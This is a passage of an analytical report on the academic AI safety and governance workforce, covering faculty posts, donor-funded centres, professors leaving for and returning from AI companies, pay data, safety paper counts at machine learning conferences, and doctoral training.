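Daniel Schiff has been an assistant professor of technology policy in Purdue University's political science department since 2022. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Schiff, 2026) lists the governance of AI first among his research interests and does not list AI safety. He co-directs Purdue's Governance and Responsible AI Lab. He spent part of his first two years on leave at JPMorgan Chase, where he led work on responsible AI, and then returned to Purdue. He should face a tenure decision within about two years, if Purdue follows the usual timetable.

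Caputo is harder to classify. He studies how law can govern AI and draws on technical research in alignment, evaluation and control, so the content of his work makes him a governance professor, whatever he calls it. A count based on the content of people's work could include all four professors, but one based on how they describe themselves might include only Casper.

### Fixed-term jobs at policy centres

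Many of the best-known people in AI governance have never held a permanent academic post. They work at university centres funded largely by donors, on contracts that end with the grant.

Most of the people listed at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) are research associates or managers, according to an undated staff list from CSaP, another Cambridge centre (*Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*). One, Charlotte Hammer, is an assistant professor, but she works on health security. In 2025 CSER advertised a 12-month research assistant job, three days a week, on subjects including nuclear war and how AI affects people's ability to manage catastrophic risks (CSER's *Research Assistant (Part Time, Fixed Term)*).

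Even the director's post depended on a donor. According to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge*, the institute recommended a $1 million grant, and its support let the centre fund a five-year post for Matthew Connelly from July 2023. By the time of the 2025 advertisement, S. M. Amadae was director.

In 2015, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped that the Leverhulme money would lead to lasting careers. He now directs a programme on advanced AI that the centre shares with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. CSaP's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* lists him as programme director and research affiliate, neither of which is a professorship. One researcher estimates that only about a quarter of the Leverhulme centre's work concerns the governance of highly advanced AI.

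Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology began in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Its staff are mostly research fellows and analysts, who advise policymakers and do little of the teaching that would justify a faculty post. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was the best-known group of this kind, and its researchers had to find work elsewhere when it closed.

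Philosophers have similar temporary jobs. *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* (Weinberg, October 2026) describes two groups that were hiring postdocs. The London School of Economics had received $5.3 million from the foundation Good Ventures for a group that will study the largest-scale problems raised by advanced AI. At Toronto, Longview Philanthropy is paying for research on whether AI systems could be conscious. Good Ventures is also the main funder of Coefficient Giving, which paid for the Berkeley centre. If Good Ventures cut back, philosophy postdocs in London and alignment postdocs in Berkeley could lose their jobs at the same time.

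These centres have still helped create permanent posts, because a few years at one can qualify a researcher for a professorship. Casper spent part of his doctorate at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that offers similar short research jobs.

### Whether governance and philosophy are growing faster

The number of professors of AI governance and philosophy may be growing faster than the number of technical safety professors, but the evidence is weak. McAleese gives a growth rate of 30 percent a year for non-technical staff and 21 percent for technical staff, but most of those people work outside universities.

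In Lassiter's figures, the share of new advertisements rose from 1 to 16 percent over twelve years. That is about 26 percent a year, almost the same as the 25 percent a year estimated for safety professors since 2016. Rounding in the 1 percent alone means the true rate could be anywhere from 22 to 33 percent. The figures also cover every kind of philosophy of AI, and they don't measure the number of people in post.

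Job prospects over the next few years look better for philosophers of AI than for computer scientists. Computing departments are losing assistant professors, whereas philosophy chairs have found that AI is one of the few things their administrators will fund. But computing departments are so much larger that they would still add more safety professors. If one in fifty of their hires worked on safety, as assumed earlier, they would add about six a year, compared with perhaps three or four in philosophy on a generous assumption.

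Policy and information schools would add a few more, such as Casper and Kapoor. Governance and philosophy started from a smaller base, so even three or four hires a year could make them grow faster in percentage terms. But AI companies are hiring from the same small group. In 2026 Google DeepMind hired the Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin and Anthropic hired Harvey Lederman of NYU, though both academics kept their university affiliations, according to Times Higher Education's *Asia embraces philosophy and AI courses*.

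Someone could test these guesses by finding out whom each department in Lassiter's data hired and reading what they have published since. Until someone does, it is safe to say that AI posts in philosophy have multiplied, but not that AI safety posts have.

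## How professors leave for AI companies, and how many return

Some professors who join AI companies split the week between the two employers, some go on leave from the university, and some resign. The choice determines who supervises the doctoral students, whether the department can hire a successor, and whether the professor still appears in a count of AI safety faculty.

### Second jobs, leave and resignation

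By 2018 Facebook had hired at least a dozen AI researchers into roles shared with a university, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018). The company said it avoided taking too many from any one faculty, to avoid depleting it. Critics objected to a split that gave the company 80 percent of a professor's time and the university 20 percent. A professor on those terms still counts as one person in a list of posts, but supervises students for only about one day a week. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and two other computer science professors argued in a blog post, "You Cannot Serve Two Masters", that the model harms students and holds back research. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed an even split as a compromise. Every critic Axios interviewed would have preferred companies to fund academic research through chairs, fellowships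 and grants.

Professors who join AI companies may now find it harder to keep their university posts. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that before ChatGPT was released, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's research laboratory would often let established academics keep a university appointment, at least part time. Some professors told Fortune that nothing had changed since. Others disagreed, including Bari of NYU, who thought that competition for talent had made dual posts rarer. A company that pays someone millions of dollars a year has good reason to want them full time. Some safety researchers can still hold both posts, such as Roger Grosse, who divides his time between the University of Toronto and Anthropic.

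Leave usually lasts a year or two at first, and the professor can ask to extend it. The university normally stops paying the salary and can spend the money on temporary teachers, but not on a permanent successor. Current doctoral students need a second supervisor or have to meet the professor by video, and the professor rarely takes on new students. A count of professors' names does not show these effects. Samuel Bowman has been on leave from NYU for more than four years. BCG's *How Universities Lead AI Research* (2026) notes that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, remains on leave from a physics professorship at Johns Hopkins. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so he has probably been away for about five years.

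When a professor resigns, the university gets the faculty position back and may or may not use it to hire in the same subject. The professor's students must find another supervisor, leave, or follow the professor. When Geoffrey Hinton moved from the University of Toronto to Google in 2013, two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, went with him. Only a resignation should reduce the number of safety professors.

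Leave can also turn into resignation. Ben Levinstein, an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Illinois who worked on decision theory and the philosophy of AI, took leave to work at Anthropic. In March, Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026) announced that he would leave Illinois in the autumn to stay at the company. Leiter wondered whether any tenured philosopher had left for an AI company before. Readers suggested Joshua Cohen, who went from Stanford to Apple's internal university, and Lisa Miracchi Titus, who gave up tenure at the University of Denver to work at Meta. Philosophers have rarely left this way, compared with computer scientists.

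### Pay and departures in census records

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on who leaves. Earlier studies mostly tracked academics through their publications, which works poorly for people who publish less once they leave. Akcigit and his co-authors instead matched people who had published scientific papers to US Census Bureau employment records, which cover over 95 percent of private-sector jobs and give each person's employer and quarterly earnings. They counted people as AI researchers if they had published more in AI or a closely related subject than in any other field, and followed the resulting 42,000 people from 2001 to 2021.

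Between 2001 and 2021, pay for the best-paid researchers grew much faster in industry than in universities. The threshold for the top 1 percent rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million a year in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars. The gap therefore grew from about $294,000 to about $1.5 million. The industry figures are too low, because the records include exercised stock options but not unexercised ones or capital gains. The records also end a year before ChatGPT's release.

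Most people who move get far less than $1.94 million. Researchers who went from a university to industry earned 63 percent more than similar researchers who moved from one university to another. For scientists in all fields, the difference was 23 percent. A Berkeley assistant professor who earns $162,800 with full summer pay would get about $265,000 after a 63 percent rise. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) opens with a much larger figure, the $250 million over four years that Meta reportedly offered to one start-up founder.

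The share of academic AI researchers who moved to industry each year rose from about 2.2 percent around 2010 to 3.4 percent by the end of the period studied. Researchers under 40 were more likely to leave, and their rate rose from 4.4 percent in 2010 to 6.6 percent in 2021. After 2017, the increase among younger researchers came entirely from moves to large, old firms, meaning those with at least 1,000 employees and 20 years in business. That definition excludes OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, so researchers' destinations have probably changed since the records ended.

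This study counts doctoral students and adjunct lecturers who have published a paper as academics, so many of the moves are students taking a first proper job rather than professors leaving. The 6.6 percent departure rate for everyone under 40 is therefore a poor guide to the rate for assistant professors, who have already turned down industry at least once.

Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who went to industry between 2004 and 2018 with researchers of the same age and field who changed universities in the same year. This is better than comparing leavers with those who stayed put, because everyone in both groups was willing to change jobs. Three years on, those in industry wrote about 65 percent fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison group. They were 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year, and their patents rose more than sixfold.

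Safety researchers might not follow that pattern. Most people in the sample did not work on safety, and a company has more reason to keep a better advertising model secret than a method for detecting deception in chatbots. Safety researchers would probably still publish less after moving than before, since a company has to approve what they release.

In the same records, the share of academic AI researchers, including professors, who held jobs with more than one employer rose from 9.9 percent between 2001 and 2016 to 11.5 percent from 2017 to 2021. The share did not change for scientists in general. The true number is higher, because the records miss consulting and contract work, and many professors work for companies this way.

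### The moves of 2026

In 2026 The Atlantic counted at least 22 professors who had left their posts or taken leave to work at four AI companies. Many of them, such as the economists Anthropic and Google hired to study AI's effect on jobs, do not work on safety, but four cases are more closely related to it.

Two computer scientists known for research on trustworthy AI, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of Illinois, joined Meta in July. Koyejo went to its superintelligence laboratory, and it was unclear at the time whether he would go on teaching or be fully on leave. These details come from 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese account of reporting by the technology news site The Information.

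Levinstein is the third. With his departure, Illinois lost a philosopher of AI and a specialist in trustworthy AI within a few months.

Jacob Tsimerman, a 38-year-old mathematician at the University of Toronto, won his subject's most prestigious award in July and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. According to Tiku, he is on leave. His move differs from the other three because he was not a safety professor. Universities have temporarily lost a mathematician but no safety researchers, and the safety field has gained one. If he returns to Toronto still interested in safety, the university will have gained a safety professor without creating a post.

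None of the four is among the 19 professors on both lists. Their moves would remove at most three people from a strict count, and fewer if it treated trustworthy AI or the philosophy of AI as separate subjects. Only Levinstein is known to have resigned.

According to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026), Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, said she worries about losing professors to AI companies. She cited their computing power, data and coming share sales. Two of her professors, Andrew Hall and Chad Jones, are away this year. Researchers who study how large models fail may value access to the largest models more than the salary.

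### Why the computing survey found so few departures

In CRA's 2025 survey, 109 computing departments reported losing 267 faculty, but only 20 of them, or 7.5 percent, had left for a job outside academia. These 20 came from 14 departments. Another 105 had retired, 101 had taken a post at another university, and 11 had switched to part time.

These numbers are consistent with the newspaper stories. The Atlantic's 22 professors and CRA's 20 are not the same people, but the totals are close. A list of 22 well-known names looks like an exodus, even though 20 departures are a small share of more than 5,000 computing faculty. Both totals are also not far from the past average. Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* reports that Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, 149 for industry jobs and 62 to found start-ups.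 That is an average of 14 a year, at a time when there were fewer AI professors to recruit.

The gap between CRA and the census study is harder to explain. Twenty departures among the roughly 5,200 faculty in CRA's departments, excluding postdocs, is an annual rate of about 0.4 percent. Akcigit and his co-authors found 3.4 percent, almost nine times as much. Doctoral students account for much of the difference, and so does CRA's coverage of every computing subject, including those of little interest to AI companies. The rest comes from how each source defines leaving.

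| What the professor does | CRA | Akcigit and colleagues | Public lists of safety faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a second job that pays less than the university | No loss | Academic with a second job | Still listed |
| Takes a second job that pays more than the university | No loss, or "switched to part time" | In industry | Still listed |
| Goes on leave to a company | Usually no loss | In industry | Still listed |
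| Retires, then joins a company | Retirement | In industry | May stay listed |
| Resigns to join a company | Non-academic position | In industry | Listed until someone removes the name |

The census study assigns people to whichever employer pays them most, so it counts a professor on leave at Anthropic as having left academia. CRA's form has no category for leave, and the department still lists the professor as faculty. Hinton became an emeritus professor at Toronto when he joined Google, so his department might have recorded his departure as a retirement.

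CRA also surveys only computing departments, so its figures exclude Levinstein, Tsimerman and the economists. Its survey covers 2025, and the Berkeley computer scientist Joey Gonzalez told The Information that faculty departures had risen sharply in 2026. The next survey should show whether this is true of computing departments in general or only of Berkeley and its rivals.

In AI safety, the number of departures counted depends most on how professors on leave are treated. Bowman and Anca Dragan are two of the 22 people (9 percent) whom at least two sources name as safety professors. Both work mainly for AI companies, but their universities would not report either as a loss to industry on CRA's form.

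### How many come back

Very few people have measured how many return. Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70 percent of the AI researchers who moved to industry had not left within five years, so at most 30 percent had gone back to a university. The share who returned to a permanent post must be lower, because some of the 30 percent were surely postdocs or lecturers, and others may have dropped out of the American records by moving abroad.

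People on leave ought to return more often than this, because their jobs are waiting for them, while someone who has resigned must apply again. CRA's departments made 55 hires from industry in 2025, about 13 percent of all their new appointments. That is more than the number of people who left for jobs outside academia. But 15 of the 55 became teaching professors, and most of the others also took jobs outside the tenure track. Some of the 55 had probably never been professors before.

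Gonzalez told The Information that professors who go to companies should learn things nobody could learn at a university, then come back and teach them to students. He doubts that this will continue, and expects most of his colleagues who are on leave at AI laboratories to stay in industry. He said that if he had a company's research resources, he would find it very hard to give them up and go back to working with graduate students on very limited equipment. He was guessing about his colleagues, but he knows many of them, and his reason applies equally to people who study safety on large models.

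The record in AI safety is too short to show how many professors return. David Duvenaud went back to Toronto after a long stretch at Anthropic. Levinstein took leave to join Anthropic and then resigned his university post, and Bowman has neither returned nor resigned. One return in three is about what we would expect from the census figure, but with only three cases the result could easily have been different. Daniel Schiff returned to Purdue from JPMorgan Chase, but a bank does not offer an AI governance researcher what Anthropic can. Tsimerman and Koyejo left only in the summer, and their universities are unlikely to learn before 2027 whether they plan to return.

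These rates are high enough to slow the field's growth but probably not to reverse it. If there are 50 safety professors by the strict definition, within the range of 30 to 100 estimated earlier, and 3.4 percent of them leave each year, that makes 1.7 departures a year. If 30 percent of those who leave return, the net loss is about 1.2 a year, while computing departments might hire about six safety professors a year. At that return rate, about 17 percent would have to leave each year to cancel out six hires.

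That calculation treats professors as interchangeable, but companies recruit those with a reputation, who also tend to have the most students and the best chance of persuading a department to hire another safety specialist. An assistant professor hired in 2026 will need years to replace someone like Dragan, and may never do so.

### Whether leaving harms safety research

Some academics have chosen not to join AI companies. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, an essay written with Bharat Chandar for the legal affairs site Lawfare, describes friends and colleagues leaving academic jobs, including at the two writers' own universities, Stanford and the University of Texas. The two are concerned about power as AI expertise gathers in what they call the "Silicon Tower", where researchers use models months ahead of anything the public has. They write that the median OpenAI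 researcher has AI agents that do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human work. As professors and students move to the companies, they argue, society risks losing the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

The facts in that essay are also the best argument for going. If AI companies have models that nobody else can examine, anyone who wants to find out whether those models are dangerous before their release has to work there or be on good terms with someone who does. A university professor can test a model that is already out, but cannot change how a company trains the next one. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, made a similar move, though from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy rather than a university. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he said he would help design Claude's character and the written specification behind it. Universities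 have no equivalent job, and Tsimerman could not have done his work for OpenAI's safety division, whatever it involves, from a mathematics department.

The main reason to doubt this is that companies may stop their employees from publishing what they find. Brad Carson, a former president of the University of Tulsa, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the tech industry would not let them publish. He did not name the companies, so nobody can check the story. But he chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI companies, so he has no obvious motive to embarrass them. He didn't blame the companies, which he said are "not in the business of truth-telling", but he thought withholding the papers was a loss to society.

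Stephen Casper of Harvard told Tiku he worries about academics who never leave, because the mere prospect of a company job can narrow what they study and recommend. He said most people on his old corridor at MIT had some idea of working for Anthropic one day. He also said a friend who works in Congress had told him that lawmakers prefer experts with some link to industry. If that is generally true, professors who stay independent may have less influence on lawmakers.

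Access to a company's data is sometimes less useful than it seems from outside. Pamela Mishkin led OpenAI's economic research for a time and pushed the company to share what it knew about how people use ChatGPT. At a summit in India in February 2026, she told policymakers that a worker's conversations with the chatbot would give them only part of what they wanted to know. Finding out whether an AI agent is about to replace an outsourced worker, she said, requires watching a company redesign the work. Much of AI governance is similar. A professor studying whether a law is working, or whether a hospital uses a model safely, needs access to the courts or the hospital more than to the company that trained the model.

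The two arguments therefore fit different kinds of research. Someone who develops ways to train or monitor a frontier model, as Bowman and Dragan do, probably achieves at least as much in a company as at a university, and the main losers are the students they would have supervised. Someone whose job is to judge the companies is valuable mostly for being independent, and loses almost all of that independence by joining one. Molly Kinder, a former Brookings Institution researcher who now runs an organisation concerned with AI and workers, made this point about the economists who left in 2026. She was confident that they would press their employers to release more data, but warned that "there isn't an endless bench of experts" whom the public trusts. There are probably even fewer such experts in AI governance.

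Robustness falls between the two because testing it requires large models, but much of its value comes from publishing attacks that a company would rather keep quiet. Akcigit and colleagues think universities are well placed to do long-term research on robustness, alignment and safety, which companies may neglect for commercial reasons. The claim is plausible, but their data do not test it, and the largest AI companies now employ far more safety researchers than any university.

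Universities can't stop the departures by matching company pay, and Sanders and Schneier advise them not to try. In *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, as published on Schneier on Security, they recommend that universities commit themselves to the public interest instead, and give Switzerland as a model. Its two federal institutes of technology, in Lausanne and Zurich, worked with the national supercomputing centre to build Apertus, a freely available language model. A large public model lets researchers like Florian Tramèr, at the Zurich institute, study it in detail, including its training data, without asking a company's permission. But it won't satisfy professors who want to work on the most capable systems, as most of Gonzalez's colleagues on leave seem to.

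## What one professor adds in papers and trained researchers

AI safety papers have multiplied so fast that one professor now contributes only a tiny share of them. Professors also train new researchers. Training each one takes almost six years, and the field is short of people who can do this.

### Safety papers at the main conferences

Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. The three main ones, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accept 20 to 30 percent of submissions. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a study from 2026, covers all 55,794 papers accepted at the three since 2019. It does not include NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place.

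The researchers had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes: AI safety (risks from frontier models and misalignment); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The model then sorted the safety papers into 17 subfields and scored how central safety was to each paper. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety.

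| Year | Safety papers | Safety as a share of the total | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, though some of that jump may be a change of vocabulary. Safety became more fashionable after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, which gave people who had presented attacks on chatbots as security research a reason to call that work safety research. A model that classifies papers by title and abstract alone cannot easily distinguish relabelled work from real growth in safety research. The researchers acknowledge that the border between safety and its neighbouring classes is fuzzy, and they published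 the model's reasoning for every paper so that others can check it.

The study also misses a lot of safety work, because much of it appears in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts. It is therefore better evidence of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning than of the size of the field. The study does not rate how much a paper would help prevent a catastrophe. Its researchers wanted such a score but found that language models judge this poorly and that people sometimes disagree.

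Almost three-quarters of the safety papers fall into four subfields. Interpretability has 657, alignment training methods 457, adversarial robustness 298, and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, 286. Other subjects that safety organisations take seriously hardly appear. Over eight years the conferences accepted 34 papers on scheming and deception by AI systems and nine on control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its users. There are 26 papers on policy and governance, but professors of those subjects mostly publish elsewhere.

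### Who writes the papers

The researchers also searched the full text of the safety papers for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a verified tie to a name on the list. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16 percent. The researchers could not retrieve another 45 papers from 2026, whose titles had changed before publication. Over the seven years, the number of papers with a tie grew thirtyfold, while the number without one grew from four to 804.

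The 150 is a lower bound, because the search covered only the first page and the opening part of the acknowledgements. The researchers estimate that it missed about 10 percent of affiliations, but correcting for this would raise the share only to about 17 or 18 percent. A bigger limitation is that the list contains safety organisations, not everybody who does safety research. A professor who has worked on safety for ten years with public grants, at a university that is not on the list, would count as an outsider. The 804 papers therefore come from a mixture of established safety professors and people whose main interest is something else, and nobody has measured the proportions.

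MATS, the mentoring programme, led 48 papers, the most of any organisation on the list. Mila led 46 and Google DeepMind 42. Mila's figure is inflated because the classifier sometimes credited it with papers that its members had only co-written or mentored, which it did not do for companies. Counting papers with any author from an organisation puts Google DeepMind first with 107, followed by OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51. Others therefore led about 65 of the papers that DeepMind's researchers worked on.

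Authors thanked Open Philanthropy in 120 papers. The next most-thanked philanthropic funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, with ten papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with eight. Open Philanthropy's 120 are about one in five of the roughly 600 papers with a tie, but only one in twenty of all the safety papers. These counts cover philanthropic funders, not public agencies. They probably understate Open Philanthropy's part, since authors may thank the programme that paid them and not the donor behind it.

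### Universities against companies

Most of the 804 papers probably come from universities, though the conference study does not report this. Universities write most papers about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted 4,851 papers from 611 academic institutions and 1,425 from 163 companies, an average of about eight per academic institution and nine per company.

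Strauss and colleagues counted 438 papers on safety and reliability from six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and 255 from five companies. These totals split the credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, gives OpenAI half a paper. Without this split, the totals are 795 and 383.

The choice of institutions largely determines this result. Strauss and his co-authors chose six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, NYU, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington) and five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) for the importance of their research. Adding Toronto, Montréal, Oxford and Tsinghua would have widened the universities' lead, while adding Amazon, IBM and the big Chinese companies would have narrowed it. The definition favours universities because it includes research on ethics and bias, almost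 all of which comes from universities in this sample. Companies also do research that they never publish. Google DeepMind's output of papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because it wanted to protect its lead over competitors.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. Citations are an imperfect measure of influence, because they partly reflect fame and because everyone who studies a company's model has to cite the company. But the gap is large enough that the average university paper is probably less influential than the average company paper.

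A much looser definition gives a similar ranking. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety* includes any research on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few bad side effects. Using that definition, the Observatory's *AI safety* lists 646 articles from Carnegie Mellon alone from 2019 to 2024, whereas the conference study found 585 at all three conferences in the same years. Eight of the ten most productive organisations are universities or public research institutes, and the other two are companies. Articles from the leading company averaged about 200 citations, compared with 90 for Carnegie Mellon's.

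Most of the safety and reliability papers from the six universities in the Strauss study must have come from professors on neither list of safety faculty. Of the 19 professors on both lists, eight have posts at the six universities, with none at Stanford or Washington. The six universities produced about 83 such papers a year. To have produced all of them, the eight professors would each have needed to produce about ten a year, after sharing the credit with co-authors elsewhere.

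### Doctoral students

A typical professor of computing supervises about three doctoral students at a time. The Computing Research Association found that the median programme awarded 0.45 doctorates per tenure-track professor in 2025. The departments it has followed since 2020 have about 7.4 computer science doctoral students for every doctorate they award in a year. Multiplying these figures gives 3.3 students per professor.

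People who earned an American doctorate in computer science in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from the start of the programme, according to *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, a table from NCSES, the federal statistics agency for science. An assistant professor who starts in autumn 2026 and takes on a first student a year later can therefore expect that student to finish in 2033.

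A professor who trains 0.45 doctorates a year trains 13 or 14 people over thirty years. Safety professors may train more. The thirteen university groups in McAleese's table that are named after one professor average about seven full-time equivalents, including postdocs and the professor. If five of the seven are doctoral students, the group produces about two doctorates every three years.

These figures allow a rough estimate of a professor's papers too. Suppose each student leads one conference paper a year, which would be a good record. A professor with three students then adds three papers, and a group of seven adds perhaps six or seven. ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999 safety papers in 2026, so even the larger group would add less than 1 percent to the total. (A professor who moves to a company takes away less than that, since people who move still publish a little on average.)

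Fifty safety professors, a number within the range estimated earlier, would produce 23 to 34 new doctorates a year, a small number that may shrink. According to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, departments admitted 12.8 percent fewer new doctoral students in 2025 than in 2024. They awarded 14.4 percent more doctorates, but mostly to students who had started around 2020. The association expects the smaller intake to mean fewer new doctorates in the early 2030s.

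A department that wanted another doctoral student in AI safety could almost certainly find one, provided that it had a professor to supervise the student and money to pay a stipend. Computing departments reported 47,267 doctoral applications in 2025 and 5,955 offers, about one offer for every eight applications. People apply to several universities, so their individual chances are better than one in eight.

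Nobody tracks where people with doctorates in AI safety go to work. The association knows the next job of fewer than three quarters of the people who earned computing doctorates from American universities in 2025. Of those, 61.7 percent went to industry, 32.2 percent to academia (including postdocs) and 2.9 percent to government. The industry share could easily be higher for AI safety.

PhD graduates in alignment can leave the university for industry and stay in the field, for example by joining Anthropic's alignment team, whereas a database graduate who joins a bank has usually left research. Training programmes offer some evidence that people do stay. MATS reports that 80 percent of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, though the programme is prestigious and picks people who already want to do so.

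Few graduates become professors. In 2025, departments in the survey awarded 2,198 doctorates and filled 303 assistant professorships, about one post for every seven doctorates. At that rate, a professor who trains 13 or 14 people over a career will produce about two future professors, one to replace the supervisor and one to expand the field. This is only a rough estimate, because some hires trained abroad and some graduates get posts outside the surveyed departments. Safety has done better so far because it started from almost nothing, and former students such as Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stephen Casper already have posts.

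### The shortage of supervisors

Most people now enter technical AI safety through fellowships lasting months rather than through doctorates. An estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish such a fellowship in 2026, about 80 times as many as could earn doctorates under fifty safety professors in a year. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, and some leave places unfilled.

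John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers at safety organisations and found that these organisations have too few experienced researchers to supervise beginners. They therefore hire only people who can already work without much supervision, and can turn away promising beginners while still having vacancies. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses in AI safety, also found that senior researchers are scarce.

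Professors are useful here because universities pay them to supervise beginners, and because a doctorate produces the sort of person these managers say they want, someone who can choose a problem and work on it alone for a year or more. Some professors, such as He He of NYU and Casper, also supervise MATS fellows.

A senior academic may be no help with safety. In a 2020 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter's impression was that most people who did safety research at universities had supervisors without much insight into long-term alignment. That was probably true when there were so few specialists, but it is much less true of a student who works with Russell or Hadfield-Menell now. This difference between supervisors is a good reason to count only professors whose main subject is safety when judging how many beginners universities can train. Not every supervisor needs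 to be a leading researcher, though, since a good research manager can keep a group of junior researchers productive without having the best ideas.

### Whether academic work on safety counts for much

The 2020 discussion was about a post by Gavin Leech, who argued that people in the safety movement had underestimated how much useful work academics were already doing. The movement usually argued that people should work on AI safety because hardly anyone else did. Leech replied that universities are huge, and that academic work on robustness, interpretability and several other subjects bears on the control of advanced AI, whether or not the researchers have that in mind.

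He estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. To find the share whose work helped with advanced systems, he used a formula that can be written as:

relevant share = (C × a × b) + (S × b)

C is the share of AI research that tries to make systems more capable, and S is the share that tries to make present systems safe. The variable a is the fraction of capability research that also makes present systems safer. For instance, fixing a program that random noise can break makes it both safer and more useful. The variable b is the fraction of work on present systems that will still help with far more advanced ones, and most of the disagreement is about b.

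Leech also assumed that a piece of such academic work was worth only a fifth as much as work aimed directly at the problem. Even with that discount, it would take only 550 academics, about 0.6 percent of 90,000, to match the roughly 110 researchers who had published explicit safety work in 2019, by one count he cited. The formula gives that share if, for example, C is 90 percent, S is 2 percent, a is 5 percent and b is 10 percent. Leech had little confidence in his particular estimates but a lot in his conclusion that the academic contribution was at least comparable in size.

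Leech's critics mostly attacked the discount. One commenter thought alignment needs "really focused attention" and that people working on something else will seldom solve its central problems. He guessed that the dedicated safety community did about 70 percent of the work by value, though he gave Leech a roughly 30 percent chance of being right about the relative contributions. Another said he would not be too surprised if working without the real problem in mind removed 98 percent of the usefulness. At that discount, matching the 110 would take about 5,500 academics, or 6 percent of the whole profession, which is much harder to believe.

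Leech also predicted that universities would do more safety work over time and might eventually dwarf the dedicated community. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a 2023 post by a doctoral student in Amsterdam, made a similar prediction after public interest in AI risk had surged. The student argued that most people who decide to do safety research will come from universities, because most researchers are there, and that most new funders will pay for academic research because it is the normal thing to fund. The post offered little evidence beyond one member of the Amsterdam faculty who wanted to design a course that included safety and four others who had begun to read about it.

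The 2026 figures support both predictions about quantity. Authors with no verified tie to the dedicated community wrote 84 percent of that year's safety papers. The support for the 2023 post is weaker than it looks, because some of those authors work for companies and 2019, the comparison year, had only nine papers. The post also predicted that universities would grow faster than company safety teams. Conference papers are a poor test of this because companies publish only part of their work.

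If a paper without a tie to the dedicated community is worth a fifth of a paper with one, as Leech assumed, then the 804 papers without ties are worth about 161 papers with ties, slightly more than the actual 150. If the dedicated community still does 70 percent of the work by value, each of its papers must be worth about 12 of the rest. At a 98 percent discount, the 804 papers are worth only 16. So the growth since 2020 has been large enough for Leech to be right on his own assumption, but not on his critics'. The calculation also favors Leech too much, because conference papers leave out the blog posts and reports in which the dedicated community puts much of its work.

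Critics also object that academic publishing rewards the wrong problems. A commenter on the 2023 post said it is hard to get a paper into a serious AI conference unless it demonstrates something that works or uses theory to explain something already observed. He expected new academic money to go to making current systems obey their trainers under attack, to "responsible use", and to the hazard analysis that engineers have long done for aircraft. He could not see how a student would publish enough on aligning a fully autonomous agent with all of humanity to fill a dissertation. Another commenter expected universities to favor robustness and interpretability over alignment itself.

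The critics were right about most of this. Interpretability, adversarial robustness and red-teaming, all of which can be done on existing models, make up more than half of the conference papers. Control, scheming and agent foundations (the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason) have 70 papers in total. The exception is alignment training, the second-largest subfield, though the researchers who counted the papers do not say how many of those concern systems more advanced than today's. Part of the shortage comes from counting conference papers, since people who work on control may post their results online instead. That still supports the critics, because tenure depends on published papers.

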